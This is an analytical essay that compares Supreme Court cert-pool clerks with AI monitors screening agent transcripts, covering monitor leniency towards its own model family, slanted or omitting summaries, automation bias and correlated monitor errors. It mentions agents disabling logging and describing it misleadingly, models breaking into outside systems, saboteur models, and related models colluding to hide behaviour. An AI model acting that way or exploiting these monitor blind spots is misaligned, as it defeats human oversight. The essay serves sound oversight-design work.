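| −1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Open | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Shut | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Shut | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Open | 0 |

In general, the screener shuts the gate whenever the present state is closer to the screener's ideal than the decision-maker's ideal is. With *s* for the screener's ideal, *m* for the decision-maker's and *q* for the present state, the condition is

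|q − s| < |m − s|

In this example, that covers every rule between −1 and 1, and the Court can lose almost 2. If the clerk's ideal were 0.8, the clerk would keep the gate shut only between 0.6 and 1, and the Court could lose at most 0.4. Small disagreements do limited damage, so the overseer doesn't need a screener with identical aims.

The example assumes that the clerk's recommendation is final, which is true only when no justice looks further, and that the clerk can predict what the Court will do.

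Gatekeeping alone gives a committee only the power to block. Shepsle and Weingast point out that a committee that lets a bill through has no control over what follows, unless it gets a second chance later. Congressional committees get one when the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill. A conference then settles the final text, and nearly all of its members come from the committees that handled the bill. They can kill the bill by refusing to agree. The House can force a bill out of a committee through a discharge petition with 218 signatures, but bills discharged this way almost never became law.

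Overriding a screener's decision achieves much less if the screener also controls a later stage. Clerks don't attend the justices' conference, so a justice who puts a petition on the discuss list has overcome the clerk's recommendation to deny it, but may still be relying on the memo's account of the facts. In Anthropic's February pipeline, Claude models served as monitor, filter and summariser. A researcher who retrieved a discarded flag would still depend on the same family of models unless they read the transcript instead of only a summary.

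If the clerk in the model could veto the final rule, the Court would have to choose a rule the clerk preferred to −0.5, and the best it could get would be just under 0.5. The clerk would then pass the case on, and both would do better than if the clerk hid it. In the original example, the clerk hides the case because nothing limits the Court's response.

Developers should not let a monitor veto what happens after it flags something, but they can make the first response mild and predictable, such as having a person read the transcript. This probably matters more for employees than for monitors, because employees may not report an agent's odd behaviour if every report halts their project.

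### Justices who look ahead to the final ruling

There is good evidence that justices themselves sometimes act as the model predicts. In *Deciding to Decide*, Perry describes "defensive denials", in which a justice who dislikes a ruling still votes against reviewing it, for fear that the full Court would make matters worse. Perry had never heard the term before interviewing people at the Court, then heard it repeatedly. Perry concluded that all the justices act strategically on petitions at times, but that much of the time none of them does.

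According to FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Voting Strategies*, several liberal justices admitted that they had voted against reviewing cases under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. They hoped their conservative colleagues would not find the four votes needed to hear them.

Caldeira, Wright and Zorn (1999), in *Sophisticated voting and gate-keeping in the supreme court*, studied petitions decided in the 1982 Term. They found that justices considered the likely final ruling when voting on whether to hear a case, even after allowing for the usual influences on case selection. Blake and colleagues cite a related finding by Black and Owens (2012) that the Court is more likely to review rulings by lower-court judges who are ideologically distant from it. This is weaker evidence of strategic voting, because justices who simply distrusted such judges would produce the same pattern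 without predicting the final ruling.

Blocking a case is difficult. A justice who expects to lose the final vote expects at least five colleagues to be on the other side, and review takes only four votes. Even if everyone on the losing side votes to deny, the block fails unless at least two of those five also vote to deny. If each of the five independently has a 90 percent chance of voting for review, a defensive denial succeeds about 8 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it succeeds 47 percent of the time. Palmer, Montgomery and colleagues modelled the problem under several voting rules in *A Rule of Four?* and concluded that successful strategic voting is mathematically impossible most of the time.

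A single clerk writes the pool memo on each petition, and a slanted memo succeeds if no justice or other clerk looks closely enough to object. According to FindLaw, a justice voting on review may know little more about a case than the memo contains.

### Rehnquist's charge against the clerks

Suspicion of clerks predates the cert pool. In 1957 William Rehnquist, a young Arizona lawyer who had clerked for Justice Robert Jackson, published an article about how clerks handled petitions. Oldfather and Peppers recount in *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges?* that Rehnquist suggested liberal clerks might be manipulating the review of petitions and tricking more conservative justices into liberal votes. Justice Felix Frankfurter orchestrated a public challenge from other former clerks, and Rehnquist backtracked.

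Later accounts make the charge more plausible, at least for some clerks. FindLaw reports that liberal clerks sometimes recommended denial in pool memos because they feared how the Court would rule. Perry's interviews identified one chamber, that of an unnamed "Justice A", where clerks tended to write strategic memos. Blake and colleagues report that clerks from other chambers in the pool had to recheck each of the cases those memos covered, to correct slanted accounts of the facts and even of precedent. They also report that most clerks tried to be impartial.

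Rechecking one unreliable chamber's memos can take up much of the labour that a pool saves. With about 4,000 petitions a year and seven chambers, each chamber writes about 570 memos. If the other six each recheck all of the unreliable chamber's memos, they do more than 3,400 rechecks, nearly as many as the memos the whole pool writes. A recheck may take less time than a memo, but the pool exists to avoid such duplication. Black, Boyd and Bryan, in an article that Oldfather and Peppers excerpt, ask how much a justice gains from the pool if their own clerks must look for bias in everyone else's work. They had found that justices follow recommendations to grant more readily when these come from ideologically close chambers.

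The statistical studies found no clear sign of political slant. Bryan (2012), whom Blake and colleagues cite, found no influence of ideology on clerks' recommendations. Blake and colleagues tested the ideological distance between the clerk and the lower-court judge and also found no significant effect.

But this null result is weak. In the main model, each unit of ideological distance multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by about 2.4, but the 95 percent range ran from 0.7 to 8.7. The estimate was positive in every version of the model, and it came close to statistical significance (a p-value of about 0.07) when the researchers ranked recommendations from denial to grant. Blake and colleagues also measured ideology indirectly, by assigning each clerk the views of the judge the clerk had worked for the year before.

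The test could also miss the tactic that FindLaw describes. A liberal clerk who expects the Court to expand police powers has a reason to recommend denial whichever way the lower court ruled. If it ruled against the police, the Court might reverse, and if it ruled for them, the Court might extend that ruling to the whole country. The judges in the first case are ideologically close to the clerk and those in the second are distant, so the two denials partly cancel out in a measure of distance.

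Some clerks probably slanted some memos, but nobody has shown that the practice was common. A study of 620 randomly sampled petitions could easily miss slanting in a single chamber like Justice A's, which would supply only a small share of the memos.

### What random assignment can do

Rehnquist later presided over the cert pool as Chief Justice. In a memo that Blake and colleagues quote, he explained that random assignment kept clerks from choosing petitions on which they might not be "as neutral as is desirable".

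Suppose 70 petitions a year concern police searches, and one of seven chambers wants to keep the Court from hearing them. Its clerks could take all 70 if they chose their own petitions, but under random assignment they get about 10.

But those 10 petitions still get slanted memos, and no other pool memo exists to balance them. Random assignment also doesn't correct a bias that all the screeners share. If seven copies of the same AI model divide up the transcripts, every transcript gets a reader with the same biases.

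Random assignment also allows a fair comparison between screeners. When each receives a similar mix of cases, a large difference in what they escalate must come from the screeners. Blake and colleagues compared the pool's chambers after adjusting for the strength of the petitions. Only Justice White's clerks stood out, recommending review more often than the others. But with eight chambers tested against a baseline, at least one would cross the usual threshold for significance by chance about a third of the time, if the tests were independent. Even if the difference is real, it may reflect a general preference for taking cases rather than a political preference.

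A developer could do the same by routing transcripts at random between monitors built on different models. If each screened 10,000 transcripts and one flagged 100 and the other 70, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The comparison would show that the monitors differ, but people would have to read some of the transcripts, including ones only one monitor flagged, to learn which is right.

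### AI judges and their own outputs

For an AI monitor, the counterpart of a political preference that is easiest to measure is leniency towards its own outputs or those of related models. This matters in practice because developers, including Anthropic, often use their own models as monitors.

Most of the measurements come from AI judges, models that score or rank other models' answers. A judge may score its own answers higher because they are better, not because it is biased. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 8.0 on average and another model's 7.0, while human experts give them 7.6 and 7.0. Quality then accounts for 0.6 points of the gap, and the remaining 0.4 is self-preference.

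In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) made this kind of correction for nine AI judges, using expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still favoured their own answers. They also favoured answers from other models in the same family, which matters for monitoring because a developer's monitor and its agents are often related but not identical.

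Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested self-preference on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Much of it was legitimate, because the stronger models preferred their own answers and those answers were more often correct. But when a strong model's answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway, which is more worrying for oversight. This happened less when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

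Monitors look for harm rather than quality, so these results apply only partly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar et al., 2026) is more relevant because it tested how well models judge whether actions in coding and tool use are risky or incorrect. The models let more bad actions pass when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the action did not produce the effect. Developers can therefore avoid some of this leniency by giving the transcript to a separate monitor as a document, as offline pipelines generally do, instead of asking an agent to review its own work at the end of a task.

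The effect of leniency depends on what else is in the queue. Suppose a team reads the 50 most suspicious of the 10,000 transcripts from the earlier threshold example. If all the transcripts come from the monitor's own family, and the monitor understates every risk by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change and the team reads the same 50.

Suppose half the transcripts come from the monitor's own model family and half from a competitor's models, with the same mix of risks, so each half contains about 20 real problems.

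| How far the monitor understates its own family's risk | Real problems found in its own family | Found in the other family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| By a factor of 3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| By a factor of 4 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

At a factor of 3, the total is unchanged, so a team that tracks only the total would notice nothing. At a factor of 4, the monitor's most suspicious relatives fall just below the competitor's second tier, and all of them drop out of the queue. This change is more abrupt than it would be in practice because the invented risks come in a few large steps. The example is a good reason to report recall separately for each model that a monitor reads.

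Under a fixed threshold, a lenient monitor does harm even if all the transcripts come from one family. At the overseer's 1 percent threshold, a monitor that understates risks by a factor of 3 would drop the 400 transcripts with a 2 percent chance of showing a real problem, and so miss about 8 of the 38 real problems.

A developer can test a monitor for leniency by inserting the same misbehaviour into transcripts from several models and comparing how often it flags each model's transcripts. A lower flag rate for a related model doesn't by itself prove favouritism, because related models may make similar mistakes and so miss the same things.

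### Criteria that suit the developer

A monitor with no preferences of its own can still serve someone else's, because its developer decides what it looks for. Suppose a company monitors its agents for leaks of its source code, but not for steering customers towards its more expensive products, which hurts only the customers. No one would have to suppress reports of steering, because the monitor would never produce any.

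Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power describes this gap in the criteria better than the story of the scheming clerk does, because nobody needs to have intended it. Staff tend to write criteria for the harms they worry about, and they hear more about harms to their employer than about harms to strangers.

Developers also have a reason not to look too hard, since each confirmed incident can bring bad publicity or questions from lawmakers. Anthropic's response after its models broke into outside systems is some evidence that developers don't simply hide what they find. It disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and greatly widened the search. But the first three were already public by then, so hiding the fourth would have carried its own risks.

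A simple way to check the criteria for gaps is to write next to each one who would bear the harm. If the developer is the only party listed, the criteria omit harms to others. The developer could then ask people outside the company, such as customers or an independent examiner, to propose criteria and seeded cases that cover those harms.

### Telling bias from strategy

A strategic screener responds to what will happen after it escalates a case, whereas an unintended bias doesn't depend on what follows. An overseer can therefore look for strategy by keeping the cases the same and changing the consequences of escalation.

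A new appointment to the Court does this naturally. If a new justice makes the Court likely to expand police powers, strategic liberal clerks should start recommending denial in search cases where they would previously have recommended granting review. Clerks who simply found such claims weak should not change their recommendations. Blake and colleagues did not make this comparison, and their test of ideological distance cannot replace it.

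A developer can test a monitor for favouritism directly by giving it the same seeded transcripts twice, saying once that a flag will lead to a note in a log and once that it will lead to retraining the agent. The developer should check whether the prospect of retraining reduces flags more for agents from the monitor's own family. A drop in flags alone would not be enough to show favouritism, because it can be reasonable to require more evidence for a more drastic response. Finding no difference between families would be only moderately reassuring, because a monitor that detected the test might behave differently during it.

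The justices sometimes meet this standard for strategy, according to their own admissions and the voting data. The evidence that clerks act strategically is testimony about particular people and one chamber. The AI measurements show a bias, but none required the AI judge to anticipate a consequence. A model may favour its own answers because it repeats the reasoning that produced them, or because they resemble text to which it assigns a high probability. Related models might also deliberately cooperate to hide something from people, and self-preference scores cannot rule this out.

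If a monitor reliably understates the risk of transcripts from its own model family by a factor of 3, the developer can correct for this by cutting the threshold for those transcripts from 1 percent to 0.33 percent. This works only while the bias is stable, so the developer has to measure it again whenever the monitor or the monitored model changes. A strategic screener could adapt to the new threshold, so the developer would have to stop using it for cases in which it has a stake.

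## Preparing a case for the human reviewer

Lowering a lenient monitor's threshold sends more transcripts to a human reviewer, but the reviewer may still close them if an equally lenient model summarizes them, scores their severity and recommends what to do.

### The pool memo and the incident summary

Supreme Court clerks also have to reduce a long record to something a busy person can use. The legal scholar Richard Lazarus calculated that justices who did nothing but read petitions would have "about twelve minutes" for each. The dissertation *SCOTUS on Cert* (Wallander, 2014), which cites this figure, uses Justice Blackmun's papers to describe the memos that justices mostly read instead. The memos follow the same layout whoever writes them, and an AI-written incident summary could have a matching section for each part.

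| Part of the pool memo | What the clerk puts there | Counterpart in an incident summary |
|---|---|---|
| First page | Parties, the court that ruled last, type of case | Model, task, who set it, systems within the agent's reach |
| Summary | The case in brief | The worrying action in a sentence or two |
| Facts and proceedings | What happened and how the lower courts ruled | Timeline of actions, each linked to the transcript |
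| Contentions | Arguments of both sides and of outside groups | The case for concern and the innocent explanation |
| Evaluation | The clerk's view of those arguments | Which explanation fits the evidence, and what is still unknown |
| Recommendation | Grant, deny or an intermediate step, such as asking for the Solicitor General's views | Close the case, question the engineer or investigate the agent |

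In the evaluation, the clerk tests the parties' claims. In Wallander's sample of 666 granted and 666 denied petitions, a party alleged a conflict between courts in 57 percent of petitions. The Court granted 68 percent of the petitions with an alleged conflict, and almost 98 percent of those in which the clerk accepted the conflict as real. Both rates are inflated because half the petitions in the sample were granted. If the Court grants 1 percent of all petitions, the corresponding chances are about 2 percent and 33 percent. The clerk's verdict on the conflict is much more informative than the party's allegation, although a clerk who already favours review may be more willing to call a conflict real.

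According to interviews that Wallander cites, justices usually read only the pool memo and their own clerk's mark-up, unless a case is particularly difficult. Blackmun's clerks noted in the mark-up who had written the memo, along with the author's justice, law school and earlier clerkship. They added their own recommendation and, if they disagreed with the author, a paragraph explaining why. The Volokh Conspiracy mentions the clerks' "snarky annotations" on memos by conservative clerks. When one of Blackmun's clerks had written the pool memo, the same clerk usually marked it up, so Blackmun got no second opinion.

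An AI counterpart could involve the invented agent that switched off a logging tool while repairing a test and never switched it back on. A model might summarise the session in one line, saying that the agent fixed the test, edited twelve files and temporarily disabled a slow logging tool. It might also score the severity at 2 out of 10 and recommend closing the case. Everything in that summary is accurate except the word "temporarily", which a reviewer has no reason to question. Requiring a timeline would make this mistake harder to make, because the model would have to enter when logging resumed.

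### Errors and omissions in summaries

A reviewer can check a false statement against the transcript but wouldn't know what to look for when something is left out. Wallander describes a case about Citicorp in which several outside groups filed briefs, but the pool clerk's memo discussed only one, which supported the petitioner. Wallander infers that the clerk probably chose that brief to strengthen a recommendation to grant review, and the Court did grant it. A justice who relied on the memo would not have known what the other groups argued.

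Such choices can also mislead people who study the records afterwards. Caldeira, Wright and Zorn counted every brief filed in their study of strategic voting, and found that a petition's chances rose whether it had one supporting brief or many. Wallander could count only the briefs that clerks had discussed, and found a significant effect only for petitions with two or three. He suggests that the clerks' omissions explain the difference. A developer that studies past incidents through its summaries could similarly misjudge which features matter.

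Repeated summarising makes omissions more likely. If each round keeps a decisive detail 90 percent of the time, three rounds will keep it 73 percent of the time.

To measure this, a developer can insert a known detail into 100 transcripts and count how many of the final summaries contain it. Checking real cases takes longer. Suppose one in four escalated cases involves a genuine problem, and the summariser drops the decisive detail in a tenth of those. A researcher who reads the full transcripts behind 20 summaries a week has about a 40 percent chance of finding such an omission in the first week, and a 92 percent chance within five weeks.

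A summary can also mislead by including too much. Wallander found that the Court was more likely to grant review when the memo named a lower-court judge whose clerks often went on to work for the justices. Such judges may have handled stronger cases, but their names may also have made the petitions seem more credible. An incident summary that opens with the name of a respected engineer could make an agent's odd command look authorised.

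### How often justices follow the recommendation

Two studies of Blackmun's papers examine how much weight justices give the pool memo's recommendation. In *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, Black and Boyd (2012) accounted for how each justice was initially inclined to vote and found that a clerk's ability to change the vote depended on the petition's quality, whether the clerk advised granting or denying it, and how close the clerk and the justice were ideologically.

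*Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) studies petitions that reached the discuss list in the 1986 to 1993 Terms. Roughly 75 percent of more than 9,500 votes followed the clerk's recommendation, according to the excerpt that Oldfather and Peppers published.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Clerks recommended granting about 31 percent of these petitions. If the justices had voted to grant the same share at random, they would have followed the recommendation 57 percent of the time. But the sample leaves out every petition that no justice wanted to discuss. The Court denied all of those, as the clerk had presumably advised in most cases, so agreement across all petitions must have been higher than 75 percent.

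Justices were more likely to follow a recommendation when it matched the memo's other signs of a strong or weak case. They were more than twice as likely to follow a recommendation to grant from an ideologically close chamber as from a distant one.

Justices at either end of the Court's ideological range can learn from allies by following their advice, and from distant chambers by doing the opposite of what they suggest. Black and colleagues point out that justices in the middle gain much less, because neither end gives them as clear a signal.

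Justices sometimes reject the clerk's advice. In *Cotton Petroleum*, a dispute over state taxes on businesses operating on tribal land, the pool clerk recommended denial. Turtle Talk's *Tales from the Cert Pool* reports that Justices White, Stevens, O'Connor and Blackmun voted to take the case. The Court needs four votes to hear a case, so it would have denied the petition if any one of them had deferred to the clerk.

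### Whether the advice changes the vote

A justice may agree with a clerk because both see that a petition is weak. To estimate the influence of the clerk's advice, researchers have to compare petitions that the justice would otherwise have treated alike. Suppose two petitions each have a 40 percent chance of winning Blackmun's vote, based on features such as a circuit split or an outside brief, and the clerk recommends granting only one. If, across many such pairs, Blackmun votes much more often for the recommended petition than for the other, the recommendation may be the reason.

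Benesh, Armstrong and Wallander (2020), in *Advisors to Elites*, used this kind of control and concluded that a trusted adviser's recommendation mattered greatly to Blackmun. They modelled the pool clerk's recommendation, his own clerk's recommendation and his vote separately, accounting for each petition's estimated merit. In their supplement, they estimated merit in a second way and got very similar results.

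Such controls cannot account for a feature that nobody recorded. If the clerk and the justice both notice that a petition is badly argued, for example, the analysis will credit the clerk with a vote that the justice would have cast anyway. The controls can also hide a clerk's influence. When a clerk describes a serious conflict between courts as minor, the petition looks weaker in the data. If the justice then votes to deny because of that description, the analysis attributes the vote to the weakness of the petition.

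Justice Stevens is a useful comparison because he stayed out of the pool. He told Wallander that the memos went only to pool members and played no part in his normal work, though some scholars had believed that every chamber received them. After similar controls, Wallander found that pool recommendations influenced the votes of Blackmun and other pool members, but not those of Stevens. If the clerks had only been noticing flaws that were plain from the petition, their advice should have predicted Stevens's votes too. This is good evidence that the memos themselves affected votes, though Stevens may have looked for different things in a petition.

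Advice may matter most to someone who hasn't made up their mind. In another article that Oldfather and Peppers excerpt, Stephen Wasby describes Judge Goodwin, who said that a clerk talked him out of his initial position in about one case a year. More often, Wasby suggests, a judge who cannot decide asks a clerk which way to go, and the answer can settle the matter. Goodwin once wrote to a clerk that he was "at a crossroad" over a car search. These judges were deciding how to rule, not which cases to hear, but a reviewer who finds a transcript ambiguous is in a similar position.

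### Automation bias and the order of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion without checking it properly, even when contrary evidence is available. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research into how people work with automation in settings such as aviation and nuclear power, and warn that people overseeing AI can miss its errors and add their own. Poorly designed oversight can also create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

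In their account, catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it and whether the available interventions work. A summary directly affects whether an error is detectable. If the summary omits that logging stayed off, even an excellent reviewer cannot detect this from the summary.

Experience can also teach people to stop checking. Anthropic explains its employees' weak checks of agent commands this way. A reviewer who has correctly agreed with a monitor fifty times has a similar reason to agree the next time without looking.

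This can happen even if the team finds the same number of problems. In a hypothetical queue with 25 real problems, the monitor rates 20 as serious and 5 as minor. The reviewer may see only the transcript, see the monitor's rating before reading the transcript, or see the rating after giving a verdict. In the last arrangement, a case stays open if either the reviewer or the monitor rates it as serious.

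| What the reviewer sees | Found among the 20 rated serious | Found among the 5 rated minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rating, then transcript | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Transcript, then rating | 20 | 4 | 24 |

When the reviewer sees the rating first, the total stays at 20, but the reviewer now misses nearly all the problems that the monitor underrated. The monitor's ratings alone would also have found 20 problems, so the human review adds nothing. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean people and AI together doing better than either alone, and only the last arrangement achieves it. That arrangement also takes more work, because harmless cases stay open whenever either the reviewer or the monitor wrongly flags them.

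Research on advice that Wallander reviews suggests that people tend to trust their own opinion over someone else's. If reviewers saw the rating after giving a verdict and then decided whether to change that verdict, those who had called a case harmless might dismiss a correct warning. Keeping the case open whenever either the verdict or the rating indicates a concern avoids relying on reviewers to change their minds.

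The figures in the table are assumptions, so a developer should test the order on its own staff. It could seed 20 cases that the monitor underrates, showing reviewers the rating first in half of them and last in the other half. If reviewers recognise 2 of 10 cases in one group and 8 of 10 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more cases. The developer should mix the seeded cases with ordinary ones, since reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully.

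### Deciding what to show

Recommendations are worth including even if reviewers don't see them at first. The developer can later check how many of the cases the monitor recommended closing were real problems. Recommendations also help a reviewer who is still undecided after reading the evidence. The pool memo puts the recommendation last, but a justice can turn straight to the last page. The pipeline can instead record the recommendation when it creates the case and reveal it once the reviewer has entered a verdict.

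The developer can withhold severity scores in the same way. The pipeline uses them to decide which cases to send first, but the reviewer doesn't need them to judge a case. But a queue sorted by severity reveals the scores, because the reviewer will soon notice that the worst cases come first. The developer can avoid this by using the scores to choose the day's cases and then shuffling them.

Whether reviewers should read summaries or full transcripts depends on how much time they have. Justice Stevens preferred the original papers, saying in a memoir that Wallander quotes that he could usually judge a petition more easily by glancing at them than by reading "an unnecessarily detailed description" of the arguments. But a petition is written to show quickly why the case matters, while the important command in an agent's transcript may be hard to find among hundreds of others.

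Suppose a team has 25 hours a week to review 200 cases, 50 of which contain real problems. A transcript takes 30 minutes to read and a summary takes 3. Reviewers recognise 90 percent of real problems from transcripts and 60 percent from summaries. If they read only transcripts, they get through 50 cases and find about 11 problems. If they read all 200 summaries, they find 30 problems and have 15 hours left. In that time they can read 30 full transcripts from the cases they closed based on summaries, which would turn up about three more problems and show what the summaries omitted.

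Summaries work better in this example because they let the team look at every case. When a few serious cases are at stake, reading the transcripts matters more. In 2026 Anthropic audited three models that it had deliberately made into saboteurs. Automation alone identified one, and people found the other two by reading transcripts it had flagged. Anyone relying on the automated verdicts would have cleared those two. Three models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result is a good reason to give reviewers the flagged text as well as the conclusion drawn from it.

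Highlighting is a compromise between the two. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool marks suspicious regions on a brain scan and estimates the chance of bleeding, while the radiologist still examines the scan. A monitor could likewise mark passages in a transcript. The reviewer could then read each marked passage in context, but might still skip the unmarked parts.

A second reader can correct a summary before it reaches the reviewer. Ward and Weiden, cited by Wallander, regard the mark-up by a justice's own clerk as the most important formal safeguard against influence from other chambers. But a clerk who reads only the memo can correct its reasoning and still miss what its author left out. A different model from the one that wrote the summary should therefore read the transcript first, then read the summary and list anything important that is missing. Using the same model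 would repeat what happened when Blackmun's clerks marked up their own memos.

The annotations should also identify the model that wrote the summary and any known bias. Suppose a monitor recommends investigating 30 percent of the real problems and 1 percent of the harmless cases from models related to it, compared with 60 and 5 percent for unrelated models. If a quarter of the cases in each group are real problems, the monitor's recommendations to investigate are right 91 percent of the time for related models and 80 percent for unrelated ones. Its recommendations to close a case are wrong 19 percent of the time for related models and 12 percent for unrelated ones. A reviewer who knows this can give more weight to the monitor's recommendations to investigate related models and be wary of its recommendations to close their cases.

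Including the strongest argument against the screener's view is another safeguard. The contentions section of a pool memo is supposed to cover both sides, but the clerk often has only the petitioner's account. An AI pipeline can have a second model argue the other side every time. If the monitor recommends closing the case of the disabled logging tool, the second model would point out that logging never resumed and list what the agent did afterwards. If the monitor recommends an investigation, the second model would look for evidence that the engineer had approved the change.

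The studies of the Court do not test this method. One obvious weakness is that a capable model can make almost anything look suspicious or innocent. Requiring the second model to cite particular lines of the transcript, especially lines that the summary omits, would help because the reviewer could check those lines without judging which model argues better.

A summary could also end with questions for the reviewer to investigate, such as whether anyone asked for the logging to stay off. Clerks similarly suggest questions for their justice to ask at oral argument. Frost reports in *Academic highlight* that Blackmun asked more than 40 percent of the questions his clerks suggested. That figure comes from *Advice from the Bench (Memo)*, in which Johnson, Stras and Black caution that they had not yet ruled out other reasons for his choices. Even so, suggested questions probably influence what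 a reviewer looks into, so it is safer to show them after the reviewer has written down a few of their own.

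## Adding independent readers and other routes to review

A good summary helps only with cases that somebody sends on. If the only reader of a petition or transcript doesn't see why it matters, everyone who relies on that reader will probably miss it too. A second reader can reduce this risk, and so can a way for people to raise a case without going through the screener.

### One memo for seven justices

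Before the cert pool, each justice's chambers reviewed the petitions independently, so what one clerk overlooked normally affected one vote, whereas in the pool it can affect seven. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky told the ABA Journal that petitions used to get "nine sets of eyes" and now get one. David Stras, who studied the pool's memos, suspected that the cases it misses are the ones that interest clerks least. If so, a different clerk would often miss them too, because young lawyers with similar training tend to find the same things dull.

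Chemerinsky's count leaves out the chambers that stay outside the pool. When the pool began with five justices, each petition got five readings, one from the pool and four from other chambers. By the early 1990s only Justice Stevens was outside the pool, so each petition got two. Justice Alito left the pool in 2008 and, according to SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10*, did not explain why. Justice Gorsuch declined to join in 2017. Stevens has since retired, so each petition now gets three readings, one from the pool and one each from Alito's and Gorsuch's chambers.

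This check depends on each justice's choice about whether to join the pool. Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) reported in October that Alito was weighing retirement but would stay for the current term. If his successor joined the pool, only Gorsuch's clerks would still read petitions separately.

Justices in the pool have their own checks on its memos. Turtle Talk's *Justice Alito Leaves the Cert Pool* (2008) reproduces a New York Times article in which the scholar Todd Peppers says that some justices, including Ginsburg and Powell, had their clerks review other chambers' memos and occasionally write new ones. According to the ABA Journal, many justices asked their own clerks for an additional review after one clerk became known for careless memos, but somebody had to notice the carelessness first. Ginsburg said she did her own homework whenever she thought a case might deserve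 review, but a memo that makes a strong petition look weak gives a justice no reason to do that.

The discuss list gives the outside readings more influence because any one justice can add a petition, so a clerk for Alito or Gorsuch has to persuade only one person to get it discussed. Granting review takes four votes, so even if both justices want the case, they need two more from colleagues whose pool memo may advise against it. Both are also conservatives, so they may overlook some of the same petitions.

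A developer could likewise let any one reader send a transcript to a person, but require more agreement before anyone shuts down a project.

### The cost of staying outside the pool

Each justice typically has four clerks. If the pool's 28 clerks share the 3,856 petitions that the Supreme Court received in the 2024 Term, each writes about 138 memos a year, or fewer than three a week. A clerk for Alito or Gorsuch, who are outside the pool, must review 964 petitions, or about 19 a week. The real gap in workload is smaller, because pool clerks also mark up other chambers' memos, and clerks outside the pool can write more briefly for a justice they know.

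The workload for a chamber outside the pool has fallen along with the number of petitions. The Court received 8,857 filings in the 2006 Term, according to the Dallas Express (2026), which would have meant about 43 a week for each clerk in such a chamber. Alito therefore left the pool when doing so meant more than twice as much work as it does now.

Defenders of the pool argue that it guarantees each petition one careful reading, which might not be possible if every chamber had to read them all. Critics reply that a memo written for many chambers is less candid, and that its author doesn't know what interests each justice. Stevens said in an interview quoted by GantNews that he feared the pool would also make justices less diligent in preparing for argument.

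The case for including one careful reader depends on whether hasty readers all miss the same petitions. Suppose a careful clerk misses 20 percent of worthy petitions and a hasty one misses 60 percent. If their misses are independent, one careful reader and two hasty ones miss about 7 percent, while nine hasty readers miss about 1 percent. But if one worthy petition in ten has a merit that no hasty reader would spot, nine hasty readers miss about 10 percent and the mixed group about 8 percent. The Court's present arrangement, with one shared memo and two chambers outside the memo pool, resembles the mixed group.

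### What a second reader catches

The same reasoning applies to two AI monitors. If each misses a share *m* of concerning cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one monitor's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss exactly the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 20 percent jointly miss 4 percent if their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12 percent:

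0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12

The first monitor misses 20 of every 100 cases. The second catches 16 of those 20 if the two monitors' errors are independent, but only 8 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

The result also depends on how the pipeline combines the two verdicts. The next table is for a hypothetical 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them concerning, and two monitors that each flag 1 percent of the harmless transcripts. The correlation applies to false alarms as well as misses.

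| Rule | Correlation | Concerning cases missed | False alarms (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | – | 20 | 1,000 |
| Either may escalate | 0 | 4 | 1,990 |
| Either may escalate | 0.5 | 12 | 1,490 |
| Both must agree | 0 | 36 | 10 |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 28 | 500 |

If either of two monitors can escalate a case, the pipeline misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. A filter that rechecks a monitor's flags also requires both to agree. In Anthropic's pipeline, which used such a filter, two models read some transcripts, but the second could not catch cases the monitor had missed.

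A second monitor that filters the first one's flags discards fewer real cases if the two are similar, but it also removes fewer false alarms. If either monitor can escalate a case, a similar second monitor adds little because it mostly misses the same cases.

The extra flags are worth reading only if enough of them are real. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second monitor adds about 1,000 flags, of which 16 are real. That is 1.6 percent, above the 1 percent threshold in the earlier example of a $50 review and a $10,000 loss. If their misses correlate at 0.5 but their false alarms are independent, only 8 of about 1,000 extra flags are real, which is below the threshold, so they are not worth reading.

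### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mainly on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which 349 models answered, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

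More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a monitor that favours models from its own family may also favour similar models from other companies.

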